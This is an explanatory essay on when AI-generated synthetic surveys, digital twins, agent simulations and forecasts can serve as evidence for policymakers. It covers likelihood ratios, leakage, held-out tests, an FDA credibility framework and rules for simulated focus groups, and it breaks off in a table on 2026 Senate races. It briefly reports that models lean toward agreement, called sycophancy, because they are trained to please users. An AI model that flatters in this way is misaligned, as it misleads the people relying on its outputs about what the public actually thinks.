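# When AI-generated simulations and forecasts count as evidence in policymaking

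## What the outputs are and what makes something evidence

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more text. In the past few years, researchers, polling firms and start-ups have also used them to imitate people. A model can answer a survey as a retired farmer might, react to a draft law, fill a simulated stadium with thousands of talking characters, or estimate the probability of a future event. The results are ordinary-looking percentages, some of which now reach policymakers.

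Suppose the clerk to a legislative committee receives a one-page summary from an advocacy group. According to the summary, 62% of the state's adults support a cap on rent increases. The sample is 5,000 and the margin of error is 1.4 points, but in small type at the bottom the group discloses that its respondents were AI agents. To decide whether the 62% can go into the members' briefing as a finding about the public, the clerk has to know how the number was produced and whether it would have been different if the public held a different view, which is harder to determine.

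### How people make the four outputs

The group's figure came from a synthetic survey. The maker of such a survey starts with a population table, usually from a census or a large earlier poll. Each row describes a type of person, such as women aged 30 to 44 who have a degree and rent, and gives the share of adults who fit. Software draws rows from the table and turns each into a persona prompt, which tells the model whose answers to give. FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls, gives a typical example in its policy statement *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026): a white man aged 30 to 44 without a college education who lives in Virginia and makes between 50,000 and 100,000 dollars a year. Some makers skip the table and copy the traits of real people, a method that Morris (2025) describes as popular in *Your Polls on ChatGPT*.

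The survey question follows the persona, and the model answers it. The model computes a probability for each possible answer, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same persona may back the rent cap on one run and oppose it on the next. Each persona with its answer counts as one synthetic respondent, and a group of many respondents is called a silicon sample.

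The last step is weighting, which makes each group count in proportion to its real size. If renters are 40% of adults and owners 60%, and 80% of simulated renters and 50% of simulated owners back the cap, then the topline, meaning the result for the whole population, is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62%. The population shares come from a census, but the support rates come from the model, and accurate shares don't correct errors in those rates.

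Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that purely random variation in prompt design shifted toplines substantially. Part of the reason may be that a persona prompt carries more than its literal meaning. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that the prompt "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" may steer a model toward text about race, such as a blog post on the subject, as well as text by people of that description.

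A digital twin is based on one actual person instead of a type. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised with newer models. Each participant talked with an AI voice interviewer for about two hours, producing a transcript that averaged about 6,500 words, then answered long questionnaires and played economic games for real money. To query a twin, the researchers put that person's transcript and survey answers into the prompt, instruct the model to imitate the person, and add the new question. For comparison, they also ran persona prompts that contained only the same people's demographic traits.

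The polling company Gallup uses a similar method with the start-up Simile. Marlar and Ritter explain in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel sat for in-depth interviews starting in fall 2025. The answers of the resulting "agent bank" are pooled so that they approximate those of a random sample.

People use the term "digital twins" loosely. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) uses it for simulated attitudes of whole groups, while *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) uses it for populations that respond to a policy. A clerk who sees the term on a cover page should ask whether any specific person was interviewed.

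Synthetic respondents and twins normally answer alone, whereas an agent-based simulation contains many simulated individuals, or agents, that act and affect one another. Modellers have long written rules for these agents by hand, such as walking to the nearest exit or slowing down in a crowd. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* describes a newer approach, in which a language model makes each agent's decisions, for questions such as whether a carbon tax would reduce driving.

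Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, simulated the crowd at a university's graduation ceremony, using about 13,000 agents to match its real size. Each agent is a student, a relative or a volunteer coordinator, and receives official announcements, messages from its group chat and a description of its surroundings. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then chooses what the agent does and writes its messages, while a program with fixed rules moves it through the stadium and keeps it from walking through other people. The researchers simulate the crowd leaving, change one thing, and run the simulation again. In a severe-weather scenario, the time it took 80% of the agents to leave fell by 23% when the researchers added an exit at the northwest corner. That figure is the difference between two runs of a model and was not measured in a real crowd.

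A language-model forecast estimates the probability of an event without simulating people. Someone writes a question whose answer will be known by a fixed date, such as whether the legislature will pass the rent cap before 30 June. The model receives the question with background documents, or searches the web for them, and produces reasons and a probability. The probability often changes between runs, so forecasters commonly take the median of several runs, perhaps from several models.

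Some forecasts come from simulated people. The start-up Aaru used thousands of AI agents and census data to predict George Latimer's win over Jamaal Bowman in a New York Democratic primary. Its predicted margin was almost exactly right, according to The Express Tribune (2024), though one correct prediction is weak support for a method. Other forecasts are conditional, such as "if the bill passes, rents will fall by 4%". If the bill fails, nobody can observe what would have happened. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, point out that ordinary accuracy checks break down for this reason.

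### Who produces and buys them

Investors are putting a lot of money into simulated people. Simile raised $100 million in February 2026, and by July it had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Qualtrics, the survey software company, announced in March that clients could combine synthetic and human panels on one platform. Cost explains much of the appeal. According to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people.

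Most of the visible trade in synthetic audiences is in market research, but sellers such as the British firm Electric Twin also want government business. In Government Transformation's *Permission to go* (2026), its co-founder Ben Warner, a former digital adviser to the prime minister, suggests that ministries could test energy policies on synthetic audiences. He says the Treasury could use them too, because it can hardly test its measures in public without moving markets. The article reports that the firm's models are 96% accurate but doesn't specify what the 96% is a percentage of. Warner also complains that Whitehall is very hard to sell to.

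Actual public users are fewer, and the ones on record are modest in what they do. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has an app, Echo, that officers use to try out draft announcements. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, from September 2026, describes a run on a sample Budget announcement about a $2 billion top-up to a wage subsidy. A small-business-owner persona objected to cost and regulatory burden, and a "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change once the three years of subsidy ended. The agency builds its personas on transcripts of real focus groups and tells officers that the output consists of "hypotheses, not conclusions". (The Florida League of Cities' *How Cities Can Use AI to Support Data Driven Policy Decisions* (2026) gives city leaders the same advice, nearly word for word, about AI in general.)

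The university's emergency team used recordings of the stadium simulation to train volunteers before the 2025 ceremony, and that August it wrote two of the three proposals from the simulation into its standard procedures. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which policymakers had adopted such a system in practice. eWEEK reports that governments increasingly model how rural voters would respond to climate legislation or how neighbourhoods would respond to zoning reform, but it names no agency that does so. Luo and colleagues expect adoption in policymaking to be slow, partly because elected officials dislike decisions that they cannot trace.

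A committee may therefore be more likely to get these figures second-hand, from groups that want something. In March 2026, the organisation Heartland Forward's maternal-health "poll", produced by Aaru, was in the news. Political campaigns are another possible source. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher whose team drew up rules for campaigns. Under those rules, a campaign may use a simulated focus group for internal brainstorming but should never let one decide something like whether to enter an alliance. It is unclear how many campaigns already use simulated focus groups. The Democratic pollster John Hagner says in Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* that if campaigns do, they are "keeping it incredibly quiet".

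Several established pollsters oppose some uses of simulated respondents. "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys," writes Deane (2026) in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*. Gallup will not use simulated responses for its published population estimates. Verian, a research firm, warns against relying on synthetic samples for public-sector work. These organisations depend on interviewing people for their income or reputation, which gives them a stake in the question, but their reasons should be judged on their merits.

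### What makes a figure evidence

An observation supports a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{observation, if the claim is true})}{P(\text{observation, if the claim is false})}$$

Multiplying the odds you gave the claim beforehand by the ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however precise the figure looks, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

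In the rent cap example, the claim is that most of the state's adults support the cap, and the observation is that a synthetic survey showed a majority in favour. Suppose the same system has been run on many past proposals where the public's real view is on record, and it showed a majority for 90% of the proposals that most people supported and for 60% of those that most people did not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If the clerk first thought the claim as likely true as false, the survey moves the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, which is a probability of 60%. If a good poll of real adults had rates of 95% and 5%, its ratio would be 19, and a majority in that poll would move the same clerk to a probability of 95%.

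These rates are invented for illustration, but the problem is real. The 90% sounds like a strong record, and a seller could truthfully advertise it, but the 60% undermines it. A model that leans toward agreement will report support for nearly anything, so its reports of support are weak evidence. Anthis and colleagues call this tendency sycophancy and count it among the main obstacles to simulating people, since companies train models to please their users.

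The ratio depends on both the observation and the claim. The objections Echo produced may be decent evidence that some employers will complain about cost, but they are almost no evidence about how many will.

### Why a simulated answer is a prediction

A poll measures what people think when they are asked, so if a state's adults changed their minds about rent control on Tuesday, a poll on Friday would pick it up. A synthetic respondent's answer is a model's prediction of what someone would say, based on old text, old surveys and a description of that person. It would reflect Tuesday's change only if someone had written about it and that text had reached the model's training data or search results.

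Polls also rely on modelling. Pollsters choose how to sample, how to estimate who will vote and how to weight responses, and Silver Bulletin concedes that these choices can change results dramatically. Aaru used this point in its own methodology statement. But a pollster's model adjusts answers that people gave, and those answers can contradict the pollster's expectations. A simulation without respondents lacks that check, though its predictions may still have value. FiftyPlusOne allows that simulations may come close to observed opinion on some questions and may soon get much better, but it refuses to include them in its averages. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), which reports tests by Pew, concludes that simulations estimate the public mood poorly.

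Readers who know polls are most likely to misread the sample size. In a real poll, each new respondent adds information about the public, so 5,000 interviews are better than 500, but a new synthetic respondent is only one more draw from the same model. Suppose the model is 6 points off on the rent cap. With 500 synthetic respondents, chance in the draws adds a typical error of about 2.2 points, for a total error of roughly 6.4 (the square root of 6² + 2.2²). With 50,000, the chance error nearly disappears and the total is 6.0. Meanwhile, the margin of error a seller would print falls from 4.4 points to 0.4, which makes the figure look ten times more accurate when it is hardly more accurate at all.

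Morris, Leff and Enns found much the same in practice in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, which they wrote for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. When they went from 500 agents to 5,000, the error moved from 6.8 points to 6.7. The clerk's margin of 1.4 points thus describes how much another batch of 5,000 draws from the same model would differ, not how far the model is from the state. More human input, such as another thousand interviews behind Gallup's agents, would add information.

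Repeating the simulation adds little evidence, for the same reason. If ten runs that all show a majority were independent, they would multiply the clerk's odds by 1.5 ten times, to almost 58 to 1. But the runs are far from independent, so the odds should stay near 1.5 to 1. Runs from different companies are only somewhat better, because their models share much of the same public text and sometimes the same earlier polls. FiftyPlusOne fears a loop in which synthetic data draws on polls, polls draw on synthetic data, and actual opinion gets lost. Luo and colleagues describe a similar danger in government files, where a provisional simulation, once on record, can become the baseline for calibrating later models.

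### Leakage and the held-out test

The natural way to estimate the two rates in the likelihood ratio is to test the language model on questions with known answers. But those answers, or reports of them, may have been in the model's training data or turned up in its searches. This is called leakage, and it makes the test overstate the model's skill.

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 past questions. For 50 of them, the published result was in the training data, and the model reproduces it every time. For the other 50, the model gets the direction right on 30 of them, or 60%. Its measured accuracy is 80%, but its expected accuracy on a new question with no published result is 60%.

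A held-out test avoids this by comparing the model's output with facts it could not have had when it answered. One way is to use only studies that came out after the model's training ended. Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* reports that Luke Hewitt and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and found that it predicted the newer experiments about as well as the older ones. Hewitt says that later models are harder to vet because their training data includes more recent studies and many of them search the web, so scholars may have to build an archive of studies that have never been online.

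The prompt can also leak answers. If a twin's interview already covers the question under test, the model can copy the answer, so Park and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped with the interview or with other survey items.

Elections make good held-out tests because the result does not exist until the votes are in. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a test on 14 races. Synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, measured as root-mean-square error (a kind of average that gives large misses more weight), while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. The comparison with polling averages matters because a model that can look up the polls gets some of its accuracy from them.

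The rent cap has no such convenient test. Testing the 62% directly against held-out data would require a new poll of the state's actual adults, which would make the 62% largely unnecessary. The tests therefore have to use other questions, and someone has to argue that the results carry over to rent.

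## Stating the claim and the weight it will carry

Suppose a city council is considering a weekday charge on drivers entering the centre. A vendor reports that 70% of 10,000 synthetic residents support the charge, and the council's policy analyst has to decide how much weight to give that figure. The vendor has not made clear what the figure is meant to establish, so the analyst needs to write that claim in a sentence before testing it.

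### Five claims from one simulation

With the same software, the vendor could produce a figure behind any of these sentences:

- Most residents support the charge.
- One resident in four drove into the centre last week.
- The charge would cut car trips into the centre by 15%.
- Voters will approve the charge in the November referendum.
- The city has consulted 10,000 residents about the charge.

The claims are about what people think, what has happened to them, how they would react, what will happen, and whether the city has heard the public.

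A simulation could in principle support a claim about public opinion. People's views correlate with their age, income, party and earlier answers, and a model that has learned those patterns may predict views on a question no pollster has asked. Anyone who doubts the prediction can check it by asking real residents.

The exact wording of the claim affects how easy it is to support. "Most adults in the city support the charge" is much easier to support than "between 65% and 75% of adults support the charge". Suppose the vendor's figures typically miss by 10 points, the misses follow a bell curve and lean in neither direction, and the analyst had no earlier view. A reported 70% then makes a majority about 98% likely, but the chance that the true figure lies between 65% and 75% is only about 38%. If the system leans toward approval, as many do, the 98% is too high. The analyst should also specify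 the population, the date and the question. Commuters from the suburbs might pay much of the charge without being residents, and people who like "a charge to cut traffic" may oppose paying nine dollars a day.

Claims about what people know are one form of this, and they are awkward for language models. According to Aaru's maternal-health release, which FiftyPlusOne quotes, 43.6% of Americans understand that their country has a higher maternal mortality rate than its peers. That comparison very probably appeared many times in the underlying models' training data, but to produce the figure, the models had to estimate how many people had not come across it.

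Claims about experience are harder to support. A model may give a fair estimate of how many residents drive into the centre because its training data includes writing about traffic counts, but the city can look at the counts itself. For the number of residents who missed a medical appointment after last month's bus cuts, the model has little basis for an estimate beyond the general effects of bus cuts. Individual stories are even weaker evidence. A synthetic resident may describe missing a dialysis session, but the model would be just as likely to produce that story if nobody in the city had missed one, so the story has a likelihood ratio of about 1. It doesn't belong in a briefing as testimony, although it might prompt the analyst to call the dialysis clinics.

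The 15% cut in car trips is a claim about cause and effect. Simulations can support such claims in principle, because researchers can compare simulated reactions with the results of real experiments. But the analyst needs to find out which reaction the vendor simulated. If synthetic residents said they would take the bus, the vendor has predicted what people would say, which is an imperfect guide to how they will drive. The 15% would then also depend on a second prediction, of how people's driving would change given what they said.

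The referendum forecast is the easiest to check, because the result will show whether it was right. A forecast that traffic will fall by 12% in the first year is harder to check, because the city can do so only by adopting the charge.

That leaves the sentence about consulting 10,000 residents. I​t differs from the others because even a perfectly accurate simulation might not make it true.

### How much the decision rests on the figure

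After writing down the claim, the analyst needs to know how strong the evidence for it must be. Drug regulators have worked on this problem longer than city councils have. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale in the United States, received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that want to use AI output as evidence that a drug is safe, effective or well made. Its main ideas come from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices.

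The draft defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, meaning the model's specific role in answering a specific question. A model can therefore be credible for one purpose and not for another. A general claim like Electric Twin's 96% accuracy can't establish this kind of credibility because it isn't tied to a specific question or decision.

The method has seven steps, and the FDA illustrates the first three (the question, the context of use and the risk) with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. The company wants to use an AI model to predict from lab values and other baseline data which participants are at low risk, and to send them home. The question is which participants do not need to stay, and in this context of use it is answered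 based on the model's prediction alone.

Drug B comes in vials that hold several doses, and the manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images. The question is whether the vials meet the specification for volume. The manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch, so the model's output is not the only evidence.

The FDA then assesses model risk by combining model influence, which is how much the AI output contributes relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision would be. Drug A rates high on both, because a participant wrongly sent home on the basis of the model's output could have the reaction far from treatment, so its model risk is high. Drug B's decision consequence is also high, since wrong volumes can lead to medication errors, but the batch measurements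 make the model's influence low, so its model risk is medium.

The city's analyst can do the same exercise. The question is whether most adults in the city support the charge, and the simulation has at least three possible contexts of use. Staff might use it to guess which objections to prepare for. The council might read it beside a poll and testimony from hearings. Or the council might skip the poll and adopt the charge because of the simulation's 70% figure.

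The FDA tells companies to rate the consequence of a wrong decision without regard to how they use the model. The common defence that a simulation was "just one input" concerns only its influence, and adopting an unpopular charge will do the same damage whatever the council consulted. Influence is also easy to understate. One way to check is to ask whether the council would have dropped the charge if the vendor had reported 40%. If so, the simulation had high influence, even if it took up one paragraph in a long file.

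The Drug B example works because the batch measurements could contradict the AI system. A council's other evidence may not be able to contradict its simulation in this way. A second simulation, or an old poll already used by the first vendor's model, does little to lower the first simulation's influence.

The FDA leaves the ratings to expert judgment, but the same reasoning works with numbers. Suppose the council wants to adopt the charge only if most residents support it. Let $p$ be the probability that they do, $L_{\text{adopt}}$ the cost of adopting a charge that most residents oppose, and $L_{\text{drop}}$ the cost of dropping one that most residents support. Adopting has the lower expected cost when $p \times L_{\text{drop}}$ is greater than $(1-p) \times L_{\text{adopt}}$, which means when $p$ is above this threshold:

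$$p^{*} = \frac{L_{\text{adopt}}}{L_{\text{adopt}} + L_{\text{drop}}}$$

If the cameras, the payment system and a later repeal would cost $40 million, and forgoing a popular charge would cost $10 million in congestion, the threshold is 40/50, or 80%. An analyst who starts at even odds needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to reach that threshold. If the vendor's system has the same record as the one in the rent cap example, its ratio is 1.5, and the simulated majority raises the analyst's probability only to 60%.

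Weak evidence can be enough for a smaller decision. Suppose the staff are unsure whether to prepare an answer about exemptions for disabled drivers. Preparing takes two hours, and not having an answer when someone asks would mean ten hours of follow-up, so the threshold for preparing is 2/10, or 20%. The staff think there is a 15% chance that someone will ask. If the synthetic residents then raise the subject, and the likelihood ratio is again 1.5, the chance rises to 21%, which is just enough to justify preparing.

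If a poll as good as the one in the rent cap example has already found a majority in favour, adding the simulation raises the analyst's probability of a majority only from 95% to about 97%, assuming the simulation's errors are independent of the poll's. If the simulation later proved worthless, the council would have lost very little.

The remaining four steps are about gathering the evidence and judging it. In step four, the company writes a plan for showing that the model is credible, and the plan should be stricter and more detailed when the model risk is high. The FDA asks how the company kept its test data separate from the data it used to build the model, and why the test data resemble the situation in which it will use the model. Performance figures should come with confidence intervals, and the measures the agency lists include the likelihood ratio. If a person will work with the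 model, the company should test the two together. For the city, a vendor's success on national polls about party preference would therefore be weak evidence of how well its model works for a local driving charge. And if the analyst plans to discard simulated answers that look odd, the test should include the discarding.

The company then carries out the plan (step five) and records the results and any departures from the plan (step six). The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the plan with the agency before carrying it out. That is good advice for the city too, because a vendor that agrees in advance on what counts as failure can't choose the test afterwards.

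Step seven is the verdict. If the model falls short, the draft offers five ways forward, and each has a version for the driving charge:

1. Add other kinds of evidence, which lowers the model's influence. The city could poll a few hundred real residents, and could then also measure the vendor's error and correct the 70%.
2. Test the model more rigorously or give it more data, such as interviews with local drivers.
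3. Put controls in place that reduce the risk, for example a six-month trial with a fixed end date.
4. Change the modelling approach.
5. Reject the context of use or revise it, so that the simulation helps staff to prepare for the hearing and stays out of the case for adoption.

There are limits to what a city can take from the FDA's framework. The FDA can ask for all the details of a high-risk model, and a company that wants approval has good reason to provide them. The analyst has no such leverage over the vendor and can only decline to use the figure. The framework is also still a draft in 2026, according to the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* describes it as awaiting completion. The FDA marked it "not for implementation" in January 2025, and its recommendations would not be binding even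 in final form.

In January, the FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency released ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence about drugs. Marty Makary, the commissioner who had pushed for AI across the FDA, has since stepped down, and the agency's chief AI officer has also left. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the acting commissioner still calls AI a top priority, though it is unclear how fast the work will go. These changes don't affect the logic of the seven steps, but they do mean that a vendor who advertises a simulation as "FDA-style validated" is still citing a proposal.

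### Conditions for simulated focus groups

The closest thing to such a framework for political simulations is *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), from the Yale team whose rules for campaigns Claudio Novelli described to Karpas. The paper examines when a party may use simulations in place of the people in a focus group, a guided discussion among perhaps six to ten people that parties use to learn how voters talk about an issue. Like the FDA, it considers the purpose and the consequences of error, but it also excludes one purpose altogether, which the FDA does not.

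They rule out simulated groups for learning what a political issue means to voters, how voters justify their views, and how those views shift when others push back. They require human groups for this, however little is at stake, because the discussion itself produces the evidence and models are poor at it. They cite Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-based agents debate politics from opposing camps and found that the agents still conformed to the model's default social norms. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose simulated groups repeated the same opinions and soon stopped producing new ones.

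Novelli and colleagues allow narrower uses: comparing messages, testing how a message might fare if circumstances change, or checking which assumptions drive a result. What a party may use depends on the stakes and on how closely the simulation is tied to real people, which they call grounding. Their scale of grounding starts with personas made by prompting alone, followed by simulations built on data about real voters, simulations corrected after a quick round with real people, mixed groups, and finally human groups with AI assistance.

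| Stakes | Examples | What the party may use |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Brainstorming, rough shortlists | Prompted personas, or simulations built on voter data |
| Real but reversible choices of limited reach | Scheduling, drafting answers to common questions | Simulations built on voter data, with a round of human correction |
| Choices where errors spread widely and cost a lot | Paid advertising, targeting voters | Human-corrected simulations at minimum, and only to decide what to test next; the final choice needs validation with real people |

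A hypothetical campaign shows how they expect this to work. A party tests three messages for swing voters on simulated voters, who respond most to message A, then B, and hardly at all to C. The party then holds three live focus groups. Real voters also like A, but they doubt it for different reasons than the simulated voters did, and B moves them most. The party chooses B and uses simulations again to see how an opponent might attack it. After finding a weakness about cost, the party rewrites the message and tests it on another live group before buying any advertising.

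The example is a story rather than a test, but it shows a risk that the table does not. The simulation ranked message B second to A, and the party learned that B was better only because it took more than one message into the live groups. A party or council that uses a simulation to narrow its options should therefore also test a few of the rejected ones with real people, to check whether the simulation is discarding good options.

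Another weakness is that grounding is a stand-in for accuracy. Novelli and colleagues set no maximum error for a simulation, and one built on rich data can still be wrong. The boundaries are also not firm. The range they suggest for reversible choices includes simulations built on voter data, yet in the story they judge the same kind of simulation insufficient for deciding which message gets more money. An analyst could use the table to rule simulations out, and then ask for test results before ruling one in.

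Their advice on procedure fits a city council at least as well as a party. They warn of "results shopping", in which a faction commissions one simulation after another until it gets the answer it wants. This is a more serious problem with simulations than with polls because extra runs are cheap. A majority in the only run an analyst ordered is stronger evidence than a majority in the most favourable of twenty. They suggest that different people should commission and interpret a simulation, that someone inside the organisation should have the power to demand a different simulation or a human group, and that outsiders should audit high-stakes uses. Parties should also keep simulated results separate from live evidence in their own reports and never present them to the public as real opinion.

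They also describe a slower risk. If strategists can get a simulated focus group in hours and a human one in weeks, they will use the simulated one under pressure, and after several campaigns nobody will be practised at telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm. They concede that a party which never ran focus groups may be better off with a cheap imitation. The same could be true of a small town that has never been able to afford a poll and would otherwise guess.

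### Whether a simulation can be a consultation

The claim that the city has consulted 10,000 residents would be wrong even if the vendor's system predicted exactly what every resident would answer. The council would then know how much support the charge has, but no resident would know that the council had asked. Nobody could have mentioned a problem that was missing from the questionnaire, changed their mind after hearing a neighbour, or reminded the council later of what they had told it.

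A defender could improve the system further, so that it also predicts what residents would volunteer and how they would change their minds. The council might then be missing no information, but the residents would still have taken no part. A perfect simulation would be enough if consultation were only meant to inform the council. But if consultation is also meant to give people a part in decisions that affect them, no simulation is accurate enough, because predicting what people would say does not involve them in the decision. Laws that require agencies to take public comment reflect this second purpose, since they oblige agencies to give people the opportunity to comment.

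One objection is that polls fail this test too, since a poll of 1,000 adults leaves almost everyone in the city unasked, yet few people consider it undemocratic. FiftyPlusOne's answer draws on the political scientist Sidney Verba, who argued that polls give everyone an equal chance to participate. Any resident could have been picked, and those who were picked spoke for themselves, whereas in a simulation no resident has any chance of being asked. The answer is good as far as it goes, but it describes an ideal poll, and in real polls some people never answer the phone.

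The case for simulation is strongest for people whom ordinary consultation misses. *Using AI for Political Polling*, an essay published by Schneier on Security and Harvard's Ash Center, points out that a model can answer questions nobody has posted about before, answer follow-up questions at once, and generate more data about populations too small to measure robustly. People are often missing from consultations for reasons unrelated to their stake in the matter. Novelli and colleagues note that focus groups tend to attract people with flexible schedules, such as retirees and students. A nurse who drives to the hospital at 5 a.m. may be unable to attend a hearing or a two-hour discussion, and a poll of 1,000 may include only a dozen people like her. The argument for simulation is that simulated answers from such workers are better than none.

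Simulation might be better for some purposes, but it doesn't reach the nurse. The essay compares the method with analysing social media, which campaigns have done for years without calling it consultation. There is also reason to doubt that the simulated worker is accurate. Simulating a thousand nurses does not make up for having interviewed only twelve. Novelli and colleagues warn that data on hard-to-reach groups is often scarce, and Novelli told Karpas that language models imitate average behaviour well and outliers badly. For the people surveys miss, a simulation is likely to have the least data to draw on, and the city is likely to have the least to check it against. Errors do tend to be larger for small groups.

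The strongest version of the reply compares simulation with what officials do now. Council members constantly vote on guesses about what their constituents think, without asking anyone. If a tested simulation guesses better than they do, refusing to consider it does not protect anyone's right to participate. This is a good argument for accepting simulations as evidence about opinion, subject to the same burden of proof as any other evidence. It does not show that a simulation counts as consultation, because a council member's guess is not consultation either.

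Mixing up the two claims can itself do harm. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas she worries that leaders will use AI to learn what the public thinks and then reflect it back to the public. If the mayor announces that the city has listened and 70% of residents are in favour, opponents of the charge may conclude that they are a small minority and stay away from the hearing. The council would then see less opposition than there is, and the simulation would appear accurate.

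The simulation is more useful before the consultation. Novelli and colleagues suggest using simulated populations to work out which groups to recruit first when money is short. The city's analyst could do this for the driving charge. If the simulation produces an objection from night-shift workers that no buses run at 5 a.m., the analyst can check the timetable and then ask the hospital to put council staff in touch with some of its nurses.

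## Testing synthetic respondents against real people

The city's analyst can look up whether a bus runs at 5 a.m., but not whether 70% of residents support a driving charge. The analyst can judge the vendor's figure only by how close its system's synthetic respondents have come to real people on similar questions. Researchers have published many such comparisons since 2023, some with very recent models. On a few heavily polled American political questions, the best systems come about as close as a second poll would, but their errors are much larger on most other questions.

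### Running the comparison

Suppose the city surveys a sample of residents every spring. The analyst adds ten new questions to the next survey, about topics such as parking fees, bus lanes and the driving charge itself. A week before the interviews start, the vendor receives the exact wording and files its predicted percentages with the city clerk. This makes the comparison a held-out test, and the vendor can't adjust its predictions afterwards.

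Real and synthetic respondents should get the same questions and answer options, and their answers should be weighted the same way. In its first test, in 2025, Verasight described each of 1,500 real respondents to a model, collected a synthetic answer for each, and applied the same weights to both sets, so any gap between the two came from the answers. But a vendor's product also includes its own population table and weights, which can be wrong too, so the analyst should test the finished percentages as the vendor would deliver them.

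The test also needs a baseline, because a second poll of real people would not exactly match the first. If two perfectly random polls each ask 1,000 people a question that splits the public evenly, chance alone puts their results about 1.8 points apart on average. Morris and colleagues estimate a "sampling floor" by drawing 100 samples of 1,000 people each from their survey data and measuring how far each sample differs from the full set. A second survey is a fuller baseline because the floor includes only chance, while real polls also differ in who agrees to take part.

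Finally, synthetic respondents should be more accurate than asking the model once, without any personas, what percentage of the public would choose each answer. Researchers at Prolific, an online survey platform, tested this with a politically representative sample of 996 Americans. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating the 996 people one by one from their demographic traits produced roughly three times the error of the single question. Adding transcripts of interviews with the same people reduced the error, but the single question was still more accurate. Asking each persona for a probability for every answer, instead of one forced choice, cut the error by 35% to 48%. No method was as accurate as a second human sample.

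Prolific, like Verasight, sells access to human respondents, so both companies have a commercial interest in synthetic ones performing poorly. Verasight publishes its prompts and question wording, which makes its methods easier to check. Academics who don't run commercial survey panels have found many of the same weaknesses.

### Measuring the error

Most testers report the mean absolute error (MAE). They take the gap between the synthetic and the human percentage for each answer, ignore its direction, and average the gaps. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end. If $s_i$ is the synthetic percentage for one answer, $h_i$ is the human percentage, and there are $n$ comparisons, then:

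$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|s_i-h_i| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-h_i)^2}$$

Suppose one vendor misses four percentages by 5 points each, while another misses three by 2 points and the fourth by 14. Both have an MAE of 5, but the first has an RMSE of 5 and the second 7.2. The difference matters to a council that will use the system once, because it can't tell in advance whether the driving charge is a question the second vendor would miss by 14 points.

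Neither measure shows whether a system tends to overestimate or underestimate. To find that, the tester averages the gaps with their plus and minus signs kept, which gives the system's bias. A system that overstates support by 5 points on every proposal has the same MAE as one that is 5 points too high on half and 5 points too low on the other half, but only the first consistently makes proposals look more popular than they are.

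Another approach is to count how often a method picks the most popular answer. Suppose residents split 45% for the charge, 35% against and 20% undecided. A method that returns 90%, 8% and 2% gets the leading answer right, though its average error is 30 points. One that returns 38%, 40% and 22% gets it wrong, even though its average error is less than 5 points.

The Prolific team saw this with its own methods. The method worst at reproducing the spread of answers was among the best at predicting the most popular one. Personas tend to give the same stereotypical answer, which is often the most popular. Andrew Gordon, the study's first author, concluded that "judging synthetic data on one metric rewards exactly the wrong methods".

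If a council only wants to know whether most residents support the charge, it can still be right to test only whether synthetic respondents predict which proposals have majority support. But many systems lean toward approval, so the test has to include enough proposals that the public opposed or was divided on.

### The 2026 Senate races

Verasight's held-out test on 14 competitive US Senate races is the most demanding published comparison so far. For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a population table with 21 million cells, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and the Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification. It then used GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate, and fixed the estimates five weeks before election day. Verasight compared these estimates, and polling averages from the same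 time, with the early returns.

| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss on the margin between the parties (RMSE) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
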